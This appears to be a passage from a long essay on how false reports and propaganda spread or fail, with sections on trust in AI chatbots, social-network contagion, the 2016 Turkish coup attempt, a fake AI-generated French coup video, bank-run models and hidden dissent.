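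Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, makes a related objection about AI. He thinks Mercier is right about human speakers, because confident people damage their reputations if they are wrong. But developers train language models towards answers that people like, so the models sound confident and fluent whether or not they are right, and they have no reputation to lose over a particular claim. Listeners' checks still work, but the signs they rely on are weak evidence when they come from an AI. This is more an argument than a finding, and Kubsch says that nobody has yet measured vigilance as a disposition where an AI is confidently wrong. Users do notice some errors. In a survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 81 per cent had met false answers from chatbots in the past 30 days, but only 10.1 per cent thought chatbots gave them, to a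 very great extent, what they needed to judge trustworthiness.

People can also trust an adviser without doing what it recommends. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a real donation with a chatbot, with another person or not at all. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three conditions.

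### Minds made for small groups

Our ancestors judged claims from people they knew, not claims spreading through whole populations. Sperber and colleagues concede that our mechanisms for judging claims are "not geared to filtering information transmitted on such a large scale". In conversation, people may notice that two witnesses got their story from the same third person, but they often can't when a story spreads across a population. An idea may then spread simply because it is already widespread. Reputations spread in this way too, so people can end up relying on hearsay when they judge whether to trust a source.

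Mercier answers with an analogy to food. Rich countries surround people with cheap calories, yet even overweight people eat only about 10 per cent more than they need, so the mismatch between our instincts and our surroundings is less dramatic than it sounds. I don't find this reassuring, because a small surplus every day is how people become overweight. Modest errors of judgement can add up too, as they do for the shopkeeper who moves a third of the way twice.

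People don't check claims alone. Courts, scientific journals and professional bodies test claims that individuals can't. *Epistemic Vigilance* made this point, and *Institutions of epistemic vigilance* applies it to newspapers, while also describing a mismatch between such institutions and digital communication. How well a group is protected from false claims then depends on which institutions it listens to. Müller (2024), in *Bad social norms rather than bad believers*, argues that people whose beliefs are far from the experts' are often following their community's norms about whom to trust, and that some of these norms are conventions, like which side of the road to drive on. If he is right, we also need to ask whether a campaign can overturn the conventions that are supposed to protect people from campaigns.

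### The cost of believing nobody

Mercier thinks people trust too little more often than they trust too much, because the harm from distrust is harder to see. Someone who refuses to lend a neighbour a drill still has the drill, but never sees the favours he would have had in return. Harkness (2020), writing about Mercier's book, describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at judging whom to trust. People may learn to judge this by trusting others and sometimes getting hurt.

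This counts against the charge that ordinary people are gullible, but it also weakens the optimistic argument, because the caution that stops people believing a hostile campaign also stops them believing the correction. If the central bank announces that the old notes are still good and nobody believes it, a shopkeeper can only guess what other people will do, and they are guessing too. This is harmless when a convention is visible, since everyone can see that it still works. When the important facts are hidden, people who trust nobody have no way to check their fears. A hostile campaign could then succeed without being believed, provided it made people stop believing everyone else.

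### Disbelief is weak evidence of failure

A rumour may have worked even if hardly anyone says they believed it, because people can act on a rumour they know to be false, as the shopkeeper in the first section does. The shopkeeper who moved from 2 to 31 per cent would also say, truthfully, that she doesn't believe nine in ten people will refuse the notes. Yet she was 48 points short of the threshold before the rumour and is now 19 points short.

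Mercier allows that state propaganda may also signal the power of the state, even when it convinces nobody. A citizen who laughs at a poster still learns that the government can put it on every wall and that nobody has torn it down, so she may think fewer others would join a protest.

The reverse mistake is to assume that everyone who repeats a claim will act on it. If that were true, a crowd would have gone to the Washington pizzeria. In the banknote case, it is better to ask shopkeepers what they expect their customers to do and whether they have refused any notes themselves.

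## What personal contacts and rival sources do to a false report

A shopkeeper who hears that the town will refuse the old notes from Monday can check the claim by telephoning her supplier, asking the baker next door or listening to the radio for a denial from the central bank. The optimistic argument relies on these sources as well as on her own judgement. They protect her only if some of them have better information than the rumour provides, and if they would not all make the same mistake at once.

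### News comes from the media, influence from people

When Lazarsfeld and his colleagues interviewed voters in Ohio in 1940, those who had changed their minds mentioned conversations more often than newspapers or radio. The researchers suggested that ideas pass from the media to "opinion leaders", who follow a subject closely, and from them to their friends and relatives. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed this two-step flow of communication in *Personal Influence* (1955), which drew on interviews with about 800 women in Decatur, Illinois, about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs. If they were right, a campaign's message has to pass through opinion leaders, who can ignore or contradict it.

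The theory explains how people are influenced better than it explains how they get news. The Turkish polling company KONDA interviewed 2,676 people three weeks after officers tried to seize power (*The July 15th Coup Attempt*, 2016). Of these, 65 per cent had first heard of the attempt from television, and another 20 per cent had heard from a friend or acquaintance or had seen the tanks themselves. Most people therefore got the news straight from the media, though the people around them may still have affected what they did next.

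*A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss et al., 2012) describes a test run on Facebook on 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections. The researchers divided all adult American users who logged in that day into three groups. About 60 million saw a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, a count of users who had clicked it, and the faces of up to six friends who had clicked it. About 611,000 saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw nothing. The researchers then checked the turnout of 6.3 million users in public voting records.

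Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' faces than in either of the other groups. The message without faces had no measurable effect, although it told users how many strangers had voted, which is close to what Baronchelli calls informational feedback. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a campaign can change behaviour just by publishing numbers. An effect of about half a percentage point would fall within the margin of error, and voters, unlike shopkeepers deciding whether to accept a banknote, do not gain by doing what most others do.

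The message also affected users' friends. Bond and colleagues ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on the site and called the top fifth close. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. For each close friend who had received the message with faces, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Other friends had no detectable effect on voting, though they slightly raised the chance that a user would click the button. The researchers estimate that the message brought out 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through close friends, which together made up 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population.

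*A 120 Million Person Follow-Up to a 61 Million Person Experiment* (2015) reports that strong ties were again instrumental in a second trial, which covered 120 million users during the 2012 elections. An online campaign can thus get many people to say something without changing what they do, and a campaign that reaches only one member of a close circle has less effect than the size of its audience would suggest.

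### Why a risky change needs several contacts

News can spread through a single contact, such as a friend who has seen tanks on a bridge. But a shopkeeper with only one friend who refuses the old notes has reason not to copy him, since he may be eccentric and she could lose customers. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy use the term "complex contagion" for a behaviour that people adopt only after several of their contacts have. Switching conventions is an example, since a shopkeeper with a tipping threshold of 40 per cent waits until four in ten of her contacts have switched.

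In an experiment published in 2010, Centola assigned 1,528 people to online networks in which they heard when their "health buddies" joined a health forum. Some networks were clustered, so that a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies too, while the others had random links. The forum spread to 54 per cent of people in the clustered networks and 38 per cent in the random ones, because people in clusters heard from several buddies. Joining a free forum takes little effort or risk, so people probably need more confirmation when money or safety is at stake.

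Suppose that the shopkeeper has ten contacts and switches only if at least four of them do. A campaign moves each contact with probability *q*, independently of the rest. The chance that it moves enough of them is the sum, for *k* from 4 to 10, of

(10 choose *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(10 − *k*).

If *q* is 5 per cent, slightly more than the banknote campaign achieved among the people it reached, the chance that four of her contacts switch is about 0.1 per cent. If *q* is 30 per cent, the chance is about 35 per cent. A campaign six times as persuasive is therefore about 340 times as likely to get four of them to switch.

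People who follow their contacts also influence others. In a large town where everyone has ten contacts drawn at random, and the people the campaign moved never go back, a campaign that moves 5 per cent of the town spreads the change to only 5.1 per cent. If it moves 30 per cent, the change reaches 55 per cent in the next round and 92 per cent in the one after. The campaign would have to move about 10.5 per cent of the town for the change to spread to nearly everyone. In a real town, close-knit groups can stop the spread.

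### The same ten contacts with one source

Suppose that all ten contacts listen to the same radio station and believe whatever it broadcasts. If the campaign has a 5 per cent chance of getting its claim on the air, the shopkeeper has a 5 per cent chance of seeing all ten switch, about fifty times the risk she faced when they were independent. If the campaign owns the station, all ten are certain to switch.

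Ten contacts who all hear the same broadcast still protect the shopkeeper if each makes up her own mind about it. If each has a 5 per cent chance of believing it, the shopkeeper's risk is again 0.1 per cent. The risk is higher when the contacts respond to the broadcast alike.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. The next table shows the shopkeeper's risk when her ten contacts are divided into groups that each rely on a different source. The campaign captures each source independently, with the probability shown at the top.

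| How her ten contacts get their news | Risk at 5% | Risk at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten separate sources | 0.1% | 35% |
| Five sources, two contacts each | 2.3% | 47% |
| Two sources, five contacts each | 9.8% | 51% |
| One source for all ten | 5% | 30% |

Two sources are more dangerous than one, because capturing either of them moves five of her contacts, and four are enough to move her. A second newspaper with its own readers protects her only if some of them also read the first and notice that the two disagree.

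Independent contacts protect people against weak campaigns, but once a campaign can persuade about 27 per cent of those contacts, independence makes it more likely to succeed. In the last row, where the figure is 30 per cent, a single shared source is slightly safer than ten separate ones because the campaign may not sway it.

### Contacts who spread the message further

Conversation can spread a message or reverse its effect, depending on who is talking. During Argentina's 2023 presidential election, economists ran a campaign against the outsider candidate Javier Milei among randomly chosen voters. Argentina reports results for units smaller than a precinct, so Egorov, Guriev and colleagues could separate those voters from neighbours who had not received the campaign (*Political Information and Network Effects*, 2026).

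The campaign reduced Milei's support among the people it reached but increased it by more among others in the same precincts, so he gained overall. A second, preregistered experiment again found effects in opposite directions. In a survey experiment, the minority who disbelieved the campaign were keener to discuss it than those who believed it, and they persuaded people who had never seen it.

This supports the optimistic argument if disbelievers talk most, because they will warn their neighbours about a false rumour. But the effect also applies to corrections. If the central bank sends out leaflets defending the old notes, the few people who distrust the bank may discuss them the most. Egorov and colleagues think campaigns against outsiders are especially likely to backfire this way, so the result may not hold for a currency that nobody associates with outsiders.

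Networks can also help people act together on what they learn. Balán, Larreguy and colleagues studied Mexican voters who received information about misconduct by governing parties (*Information Provision, Voter Coordination, and Electoral Accountability*). The information raised support for those parties, apparently because voters had expected worse. Where family networks were denser, voters coordinated on less corrupt challengers, which counteracted the gain. Dense networks slow a false report that most members doubt, but they may speed up a switch that members already want.

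### Turkey, 15 July 2016

During Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, tanks closed the bridges between the European and Asian sides of Istanbul at about ten on a Friday evening, and jets flew over Ankara. Esen and Gumuscu's *Turkey* (2017) lists the state broadcaster, TRT, and the country's telecommunications and satellite facilities among the plotters' targets. The plotters took TRT but not the rest of the media. In Bellingcat's *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (2016), a colonel reports at 21:56 that his side has seized a control centre and urgently needs air force technicians to cut off broadcasting, which the people there were trying and failing to do.

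At about eleven, the prime minister went on a mainstream news channel and called the operation an insurrection. Soon after midnight, the plotters had a TRT announcer read their statement. At about the same time, President Erdoğan, who had been on holiday in the south, spoke on the private channel CNN Türk by video call, on a phone that the presenter held up to the camera. He asked people to go to the squares and to Istanbul's main airport. Soldiers raided the channel's studios too late to stop the broadcast.

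The appeal then reached people in other ways. The head of the state's religious directorate sent preachers a text message, and within an hour mosques were broadcasting prayers at the wrong time of day, waking people who had not heard the news. In many places preachers then called people into the streets. openDemocracy's *Minarets (and cell towers) are our bayonets* (2016) also describes messages to citizens' phones from "The State of the Republic of Turkey" and from the president. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, the ruling party contacted 105,000 members within half an hour. Thousands of people blocked the gates of the army base there, and its tanks never got out. By early morning it was clear that most of the armed forces had not joined the coup. The night's dead included 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers who had resisted it.

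During the 1980 coup, Turkey had one main television station, which the government controlled, and the military shut off access to the media (The Japan Times, 2016). By 2016 there were hundreds of channels. The contrast supports the claim that seizing one source is not enough when people have others.

The failure of the coup in Turkey does not prove that the other sources defeated it. The Moshe Dayan Center's *Turkey's Long Month* puts the plotters at about 1.5 per cent of the army and stresses that they had no support from senior officers. Esen and Gumuscu think the crowds and broadcasts kept undecided officers from joining, but they concede that nobody can know how the coup would have gone under more senior leaders. *The internet and the recent coup attempt in Turkey*, a preliminary account of the same night, gives the plotters' lack of public support as the main reason they failed. All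 the opposition parties in parliament also rejected the coup. If half the country had wanted it, the same phones and channels could have brought out crowds on both sides.

People's own accounts don't show clearly how much the president's appeal achieved. In KONDA's survey, 13 per cent said they had gone out that night before the appeal and 27 per cent after it. Those answers would put at least 20 million people on the streets, which the pollsters call physically impossible. The proportions may be more reliable than the totals. About a third of those who said they went out did so before the appeal, so they must have acted on something else, such as what they saw or what their friends and party told them.

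The coup was also not an information campaign, since the plotters had tanks and aircraft and used television to make people think the matter was already settled. The next section discusses this use of broadcasts as part of the theory of coups as coordination.

### France, December 2025

On 9 December 2025, a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video on TikTok, and soon afterwards on Facebook, in which AI-generated reporters announced a coup in France. They said that an unidentified colonel had apparently taken power and that demonstrators had gathered to support him. The Eiffel Tower and the blue lights of a police car appeared in the background. Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025) gives more than 12 million views, and Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French 'coup'* gives more than 16 million.

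The following Sunday, an African head of state sent President Macron a direct message on Facebook to ask what was happening, according to heise online's *Fake news about coup*. Macron said Facebook had refused to take the video down because it broke no rules. Three days after he learned of it, the video was still online, with a small label warning that it might be digitally created or altered. Its maker deleted it himself once French journalists began contacting him. He had wanted advertising money, and he told the news agency AFP he had earned seven euros from the video.

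No soldier left barracks because of the video falsely reporting a coup in France, and ministries opened as usual. People in France could see that nothing had changed around them, and every French broadcaster would have led with a real coup. The head of state who was alarmed by the video was too far away to see this, but he checked with a personal contact, the president of France.

The report's twelve million views do not mean that twelve million people believed it. Some viewers watched more than once, many were probably outside France, and others may have recognised a fake or taken it for a joke. The report could therefore have reached a large audience while barely changing what French people expected of one another.

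The video is weak evidence about how a serious attempt would fare. Its maker had no troops, no accomplices in the government and no second message ready for people who doubted the first, and he didn't ask viewers to do anything. French people might also have ignored the video because it was implausible, even without consulting another source. A better test would be a false report that was released at a tense moment, included a request for a specific act and appeared to come from a source people already trusted.

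### How people lose their other sources

Censorship removes rival sources before a false report arrives. Esen and Gumuscu describe how Turkey's ruling party had brought much of the press under its control since 2002. CNN Türk's owner had been a frequent target. That history made the channel more useful to Erdoğan on the night of the coup attempt, because he could reach viewers who would have discounted a loyal channel. If his government had already taken full control of the media, he would have lost that advantage, and plotters who captured the system would have had fewer rivals to silence.

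A shutdown can cut people off within minutes. Turkey's authorities had repeatedly slowed social networks until they were unusable during earlier crises. Grenier (2016), in *Erdogan and social media*, reports that the monitoring group Turkey Blocks tracked the practice through eight crises. Twitter and Facebook slowed down again on the night of the coup. At about half past one, the government ordered the telecoms authority to restore them because its own supporters were now using them. Opponents of the government commonly got round such restrictions with software that hides a user's location, but government supporters mostly lacked the skills and turned to television. A shutdown therefore most isolates people who cannot get round it, and leaves them with whichever source still works.

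Isolation has the same effect on a smaller scale. Someone with five independent contacts, who switches when two of them do, faces a 2.3 per cent risk, the same as someone whose ten contacts share five sources. For someone with a single contact, the risk is 5 per cent. New arrivals in a town, people who speak little of the local language and people who work alone at night have less to check a rumour against.

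Fear of talking can leave people isolated even when they know many others. Suppose two of the shopkeeper's ten contacts think the old notes are finished and eight don't. If all ten say what they think, she hears 20 per cent in favour of switching, below her threshold of 40. If both believers speak up but only two of the other eight dare to, she hears two on each side. Unless she allows for the silence, she will conclude that half have switched.

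Fear also kept people off the streets on the night of the Turkish coup. An eyewitness writing for War on the Rocks walked through wealthy districts of Ankara, where secular liberals had faced tear gas in the 2013 protests, and found nobody rallying. Nobody the eyewitness spoke to was happy about the coup, but they were more frightened than angry. A plotter who saw only these empty streets could have wrongly concluded that the residents consented to the coup.

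### Counting outlets instead of origins

The most common mistake in judging a case is to count the outlets that carry a report as if each were independent evidence. On the night of the coup, Turks heard the call to resist from more than 80,000 mosques. The preachers were following one text message and had not each looked into the matter. The authorities later investigated some preachers who had refused to make the call. The mosques together were about as strong evidence that the government would survive as the message alone.

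The number of mosques did matter in another way, because soldiers could not have silenced them all. Sending a message through many channels makes it hard to block, whether or not it is true. A government that can reach every phone can therefore spread a false warning as widely as a true one. An error is harder to sustain when reports come from independent sources.

Foreign coverage of the coup was also less independent than it looked. Middle East Eye's *Eyewitness to a coup* reports that major world outlets first presented the takeover as a success. Someone who judged the outcome at midnight by counting those outlets would have been confident but wrong, because few of them could yet know what most of the army was doing.

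False reports can reach several outlets within a day. NewsGuard's *Russian Propaganda Campaign Targets France with AI-Fabricated Scandals* traces an invented story about Macron's private life from a YouTube video to two West African news sites the next day. Some leading AI chatbots repeated the story, though six of eleven debunked it. A reader who saw it on a news site and then asked a chatbot that repeated it would have thought she had checked it. Misbar (2025) reports that the account behind the French coup video had earlier posted another fake report of a coup in France, supposedly from the broadcaster RFI, that drew more than 3 million views. A viewer who saw both would have thought that two broadcasters had reported a coup, when one teenager had posted both videos.

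Anyone judging a case should trace each report back to someone who was in a position to know. The shopkeeper's supplier counts as a separate source if he has spoken to his own bank, but not if he read the same post she did. Sources that would lose by agreeing deserve extra weight. Turkey's opposition parties had reason to want Erdoğan gone, so people learned more from their rejection of the coup than they could from another ruling party message.

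Tracing can also lead people to doubt a true report because it has only one origin. The account of how the French video was made rests largely on one AFP interview with its maker, who had first-hand knowledge. An independent source may also lose its independence if it changes owner, loses its reporters or starts taking its news from the same place as its rivals, including from a shared AI assistant.

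## When one public signal is enough: coups, bank runs and hidden dissent

The false report of a coup in France drew more than 12 million views and changed almost nothing there, but a mistaken announcement in East Berlin on 9 November 1989 led to the opening of the Berlin Wall that night. Shortly before seven in the evening, Günter Schabowski, a senior member of the ruling party, read out new travel rules at a televised press conference. The government had planned for people to start applying for visas the next day, but when a reporter asked when the rules took effect, Schabowski said that, as far as he knew, it was immediately. Later, a West German news presenter told viewers, many of them in East Berlin, that the gates in the Wall were wide open, though most were still shut. Thousands more people went to the crossings, and at about half past eleven the officers at Bornholmer Strasse, who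 had no orders and faced a huge crowd, let everyone through.

These people already wanted to travel. The broadcasts led each of them to expect many others at the crossing, and guards can turn back one family much more easily than a crowd. Evidence that campaigns change few minds therefore doesn't show that a government is safe in a case like this. But the East German government was already failing. Its leader, Erich Honecker, had lost power three weeks earlier, and tens of thousands of citizens were leaving through Czechoslovakia. The same slip ten years earlier would probably have done little.

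### What a public signal adds to its content

In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public signals such as ceremonies, rallies and popular broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone in the audience knows that the others are watching too. One of his examples is Apple's advertisement introducing the Macintosh during the 1984 Super Bowl, the American football final. The computer was more useful to each buyer if many other people bought one, and viewers knew that many others had just heard of it. Chwe found that the makers of such products paid more per viewer to advertise on the most popular programmes. If advertisements worked only by persuading each viewer separately, a thousand viewers would be worth the same to an advertiser on any programme.

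The political scientist Eric Arias tried to separate persuasion from this second effect in 2013, in San Bartolomé Quialana, a Mexican town of about 2,500 people. He worked with UNESCO to produce a 57-minute audio soap opera in which a loving husband gradually becomes violent. The script presented the rejection of violence as the town's own view. In districts where hills blocked the town hall's loudspeaker, Arias's staff gave randomly chosen households a CD to play at home and hinted that few others had one. In districts where people could hear the loudspeaker, he broadcast the programme and also invited randomly chosen households to listen together in a cafeteria. Over the next few days, his staff interviewed 340 people in 200 households.

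People with the CD answered much like those who had heard nothing. Compared with them, people invited to the cafeteria were 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a women's support group, and 20 points more likely to say they would intervene or call the police if a neighbour was beating his wife. Their view of how seriously their neighbours took such violence rose by about two thirds of a standard deviation, roughly twice as much as their own view of how common it was.

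Both groups heard the same words, so the difference came either from knowing about the audience or from where they lived. Arias could not assign the hills at random, but the two parts of the town were alike on the characteristics he could check. Only about one invited household in four went to the cafeteria, though others may have listened from home. The loudspeaker without an invitation also changed what people thought of their neighbours, but had a weaker effect on what they said they would do. People who had listened publicly also became more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent. Arias suggests that the programme may have made the extent of the violence common knowledge.

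A public signal has to reach the people one coordinates with. Gonzalez-Torres (2022), in *Local Media and the Shaping of Social Norms*, studied a public-health campaign on community radio during Guinea's Ebola epidemic. She estimates that 13 per cent of cases would have been prevented if places that could hear only a neighbouring community's station had also had their own.

Broadcasts can also strengthen a convention. In *The media or the message*, Glennerster, Murray and Pouliquen (2022) describe an experiment that gave radios to 1,600 women in Burkina Faso, half of them in areas with an intensive family planning campaign. Without the campaign, a radio made women 5.2 percentage points less likely to use contraception. The drop was mainly among women who wanted fewer children, which fits the idea that listening increased the pressure to do what most women in the area did. In the campaign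 areas, a radio raised contraceptive use by about 5 points, but mainly because women learned more about contraception, so a broadcast that changes behaviour doesn't necessarily do so by changing expectations about others.

### Propaganda that nobody has to believe

Governments can use public signals to keep people obedient. Trajan's Column in Rome has about a thousand figures carved over a height of thirty metres, and people on the ground cannot make out most of them. The historian Paul Veyne argued that the emperor did not need anyone to read them, because the excess itself expressed his power. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post, uses the column to introduce Haifeng Huang's study of compulsory political education at a Chinese university. Only 8 per cent of the students in his survey said they studied for these courses even somewhat actively. Those who remembered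 more of the content were no more satisfied with the government than similar students who remembered less, but they were less willing to join dissent. Huang argues that the courses convinced them the government was strong, even if they did not think it was good.

The blogger wondered whether more capable students might simply judge the state's strength more accurately. A commenter signing as "HF" replied that the study compared students of similar academic standing, whose attention to the lectures differed for other reasons. This answers part of the objection, but students who pay attention to dull official lectures may also be more cautious.

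In 2018, researchers tested how propaganda affects what people expect of others. They showed some of 895 Chinese internet users a real item from state media, such as a video about the country's achievements, and compared them with a group that saw nothing. The propaganda raised people's own support for the government by 3.9 percentage points and their estimate of an average person's support by 9.2 points. It did not change how stable they thought the regime was, but they believed it changed how stable others thought it was. They also expected others to be less willing to protest.

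Respondents' own willingness to protest did not change overall. The researchers' analysis suggests that expecting others to be less willing lowered it, while two of the four items raised it in some other way. This breakdown is less certain than the other results because the survey asked people about their own willingness before asking about anyone else's.

Such displays can become less effective when a government contradicts itself. *Twisted Tongue* reports a survey experiment from December 2022, when China was abandoning its strict Covid policy. Heavy-handed propaganda for reopening became less effective at deterring protest because it strengthened the belief that protesters had been right.

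### How expectations can break a solvent bank

The claim in the optimistic argument that early switchers lose does not hold for bank deposits. A driver who is the only one to switch sides of the road is worse off, but a depositor who is the only one to withdraw loses almost nothing, and the first to withdraw from a failing bank are paid in full.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026) set out a simple model of this in *Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure*. To use round numbers, suppose a bank owes its depositors 90, holds 10 in cash and has made loans of 100. If it can wait for its borrowers, it can pay every depositor as long as the borrowers repay at least 80. If all the depositors demand their money today, the bank has to close, and a receiver who sells the loans in a hurry gets a fifth less than they are worth. The depositors then get all their money back only if the loans are worth at least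 100. If the loans are worth between 80 and 100, the bank survives if depositors leave their money in and fails if they all take it out, and both outcomes are equilibria. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the best-known version of this idea in 1983, and in their model nothing about the bank itself determines which outcome occurs.

That uncertainty partly results from assuming that the bank's condition is common knowledge. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a coordination game can have a single outcome if each player has her own slightly inaccurate information. They called such games "global games". Stephen Morris, who also wrote *Contagion*, and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to bank runs in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*.

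Let θ be the share of its deposits that a bank could pay out at once, so that it fails if a larger share of depositors withdraw. Let *c* be the cost of withdrawing as a fraction of what a depositor would lose by staying in a failing bank. Each depositor has only her own estimate of θ, which is close but not exact. Consider the depositor whose estimate leaves her undecided. She cannot tell whether most others have seen slightly better or slightly worse news, so she treats every share of withdrawals from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. To her, the chance that more than θ will withdraw is 1 − θ, and she is undecided when this equals *c*. The bank therefore fails if

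θ < 1 − *c*.

If *c* is 0.5, a bank that could pay out 80 per cent of its deposits is safe. If a telephone app reduces *c* to 0.1, the same bank fails, because it would now need to be able to pay out 90 per cent. The bank's finances and the cost of leaving determine the outcome, so a rumour does not change it.

A public signal can undo this result. Suppose that everyone also reads the same report on the bank. Write σ₁ for the typical error in a depositor's own estimate and σ₂ for the typical error in the report, both as shares of deposits. In the standard model, where errors follow a bell curve, there is a single outcome whatever the report contains if

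σ₁ ≤ √(2π) × σ₂²,

where √(2π) is about 2.5. Say that depositors' own estimates are typically out by 5 percentage points, *c* is 0.5, and the report puts θ at 50 per cent. If the report is typically out by 20 points, the right-hand side is 0.10, which is more than 0.05, so there is one outcome. The bank fails if it can pay less than half its deposits. If the report is typically out by 10 points, the right-hand side falls to 0.025 and the condition fails. Depositors may now run unless the bank could pay more than 99 per cent, or they may stay put unless it could pay less than 1 per cent. Both are equilibria.

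The better report is still only half as accurate as a depositor's own estimate. It matters so much because she knows everyone else has read it too. A source that everyone follows and trusts can therefore make several outcomes possible, even if it is honest and less accurate than what people already know.

The formula is hard to apply to a real bank. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list objections other economists had raised. One is that nobody knows what these signals are in real life, which makes it hard to argue about their relative accuracy. Another is that prices are themselves public signals. When depositors trade on what they know, the bank's share price reveals it to everyone, and several outcomes may become possible again.

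### Nearly four thousand runs on American banks

Economists long disagreed about how many banks could fail because of expectations alone. Correia and colleagues used language models to search 372 million newspaper articles and found 3,984 runs on individual American banks between 1863 and 1934, before federal deposit insurance. They then matched the runs on national banks with those banks' accounts.

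A national bank's chance of failing in a given year was about 0.8 per cent, and a run raised it by 38 percentage points. Most banks that had a run still survived. A run raised the chance of failure by 59 points among the weakest tenth of banks, judged by their accounts before the run, and by about 10 points among the strongest tenth. The accounts also predicted failures better than they predicted runs, scoring 0.87 for failures and 0.69 for runs on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

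The most relevant cases for an information campaign are 53 runs that newspapers blamed on a specific falsehood or misunderstanding. Depositors ran on the First National Bank of Minneapolis after newspapers confused it with a bank in Memphis. In Los Angeles in 1910, a crowd gathered to watch a famous boxer deposit his money, and other people mistook it for a run and started one. These runs raised the chance of failure by 11 percentage points, which would be about six banks out of 53. They caused no failures among the strongest third of banks. A false rumour did bring down the First National Bank of Clovis, New Mexico, in 1924, but examiners found all its assets were of doubtful quality, and depositors recovered only 29 per cent of their money.

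Strong banks survived partly by sending public signals, such as a conspicuous delivery of cash. They also paid out promptly or borrowed from other banks. Some closed temporarily while examiners checked their books. Suppose this check costs the bank in the example 5 per cent of the value of its loans, instead of the fifth lost in a hurried sale. The bank then survives a run if its loans are worth a little over 84, so the range of loan values in which expectations alone can ruin it shrinks from 80–100 to 80–84.

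The evidence is weaker for banks that were weak but solvent. The companion review *Bank Failures* (2026) says that it does not separate the effects of insolvency and runs in these banks. On average, the failed banks' assets covered 75 per cent of what they owed, which suggests that most were insolvent before any run, unless closing them destroyed a great deal of value. There are also only 53 cases, and most were accidents, whereas a campaigner could target a weak bank at a bad time.

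Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies in California, was already weak when its depositors ran. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities and needed new capital. Its customers knew one another and shared the same investors, and many discussed the news in group chats. They withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the morning after, when regulators closed the bank. The two sums came to more than four fifths of the bank's deposits, and about nine tenths of all its deposits were above the insurance limit. The teaching notes *Bank Runs and Failures* point out that the banks that failed that month had already suffered large losses on long-term securities. The run made Silicon Valley Bank fail faster, and the bank might have survived without it, since its securities would eventually have been repaid in full.

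Two Bulgarian banks show the difference more clearly. In June 2014, depositors ran on Corporate Commercial Bank, which closed, and auditors later found a very large shortfall in its accounts. A week later, emails and text messages spread alarming claims about another bank, First Investment Bank, and its customers withdrew about 800 million leva (€400 million) in a day. The police arrested several people on suspicion of spreading the claims. The bank reopened after the weekend with emergency state support and survived.

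### Coups as a contest over what officers expect

An army officer who hears that a coup has begun has to decide whether to join it, resist it or wait. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers care more about being on the winning side and keeping soldiers from fighting one another than about which side wins. An officer who thinks the others will accept the coup should therefore accept it too, so plotters need to make each officer believe that the outcome is settled, even if most of the army doesn't support them.

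Singh compiled a list of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and spent about 300 hours interviewing people who had taken part in coups, mostly in Ghana. Attempts led by the most senior officers succeeded about two thirds of the time, those from the middle ranks about two times in five, and those from the lowest ranks less than a third of the time. Generals can call a meeting and see who objects, but a colonel can't, so he needs a broadcast. Whoever controls the main station can announce that the army has taken over, and every officer who hears it knows that the others are hearing it too. If the announcement sounds confident and nobody contradicts it, officers can end up going along with the coup because they expect the others to, which makes the announcement true.

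Controlling the station is not enough if the plotters look unsure of themselves. In August 1991, a committee of Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev, sent tanks into Moscow and took control of television. At their televised press conference, the hands of the man they had named acting president shook. That evening, the main state news programme showed Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, standing on a tank and calling on people to resist. The coup collapsed within three days. In Turkey in 2016, the plotters broadcast a statement on state television, but the president spoke on another channel.

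Singh's evidence has two weaknesses. Participants explained their decisions years later, when they knew who had won. Well-prepared plotters are also more likely both to capture a radio station and to win, so the success rate of coups that captured one overstates the broadcast's effect. Information campaigns also face a simpler limit, because officers can check a broadcast's claims by looking out of the window or telephoning the next barracks. A broadcast with no soldiers behind it has to persuade them before they check.

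### Dissent that people hide from one another

The economist Timur Kuran calls it "preference falsification" when people publicly support what they privately reject because others seem to support it. *Now Out of Never* (1991) uses this idea to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including people who took part. A German polling institute later asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. Only 5 per cent said yes, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

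Kuran imagined ten people who each join the opposition once a certain percentage of the population has joined. In one society, these thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The first person protests, but 10 per cent is too few for anyone else to join. In the other society, the second person's threshold is 10 instead of 20. She joins the first, which makes 20 per cent and brings in the third person, and so on until nine are protesting. The societies differ only in that one person is slightly more willing to protest, and an observer who counted protesters the day before would have seen one in each.

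In Romania, the signal came from state television. On 21 December 1989, it was showing a mass rally in Bucharest live when part of the crowd began to jeer the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. Viewers saw him stop and stare before the broadcast cut out. He fled by helicopter the next day. The army's refusal to keep defending him was just as important. In Beijing that spring, crowds of up to a million people had made discontent equally public, but soldiers obeyed the order to clear the streets, and the government survived.

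Hindsight also makes revolutions look more inevitable than they were. After a regime falls, its former supporters have a reason to claim they always opposed it, so interviews held afterwards exaggerate how much dissent was hidden.

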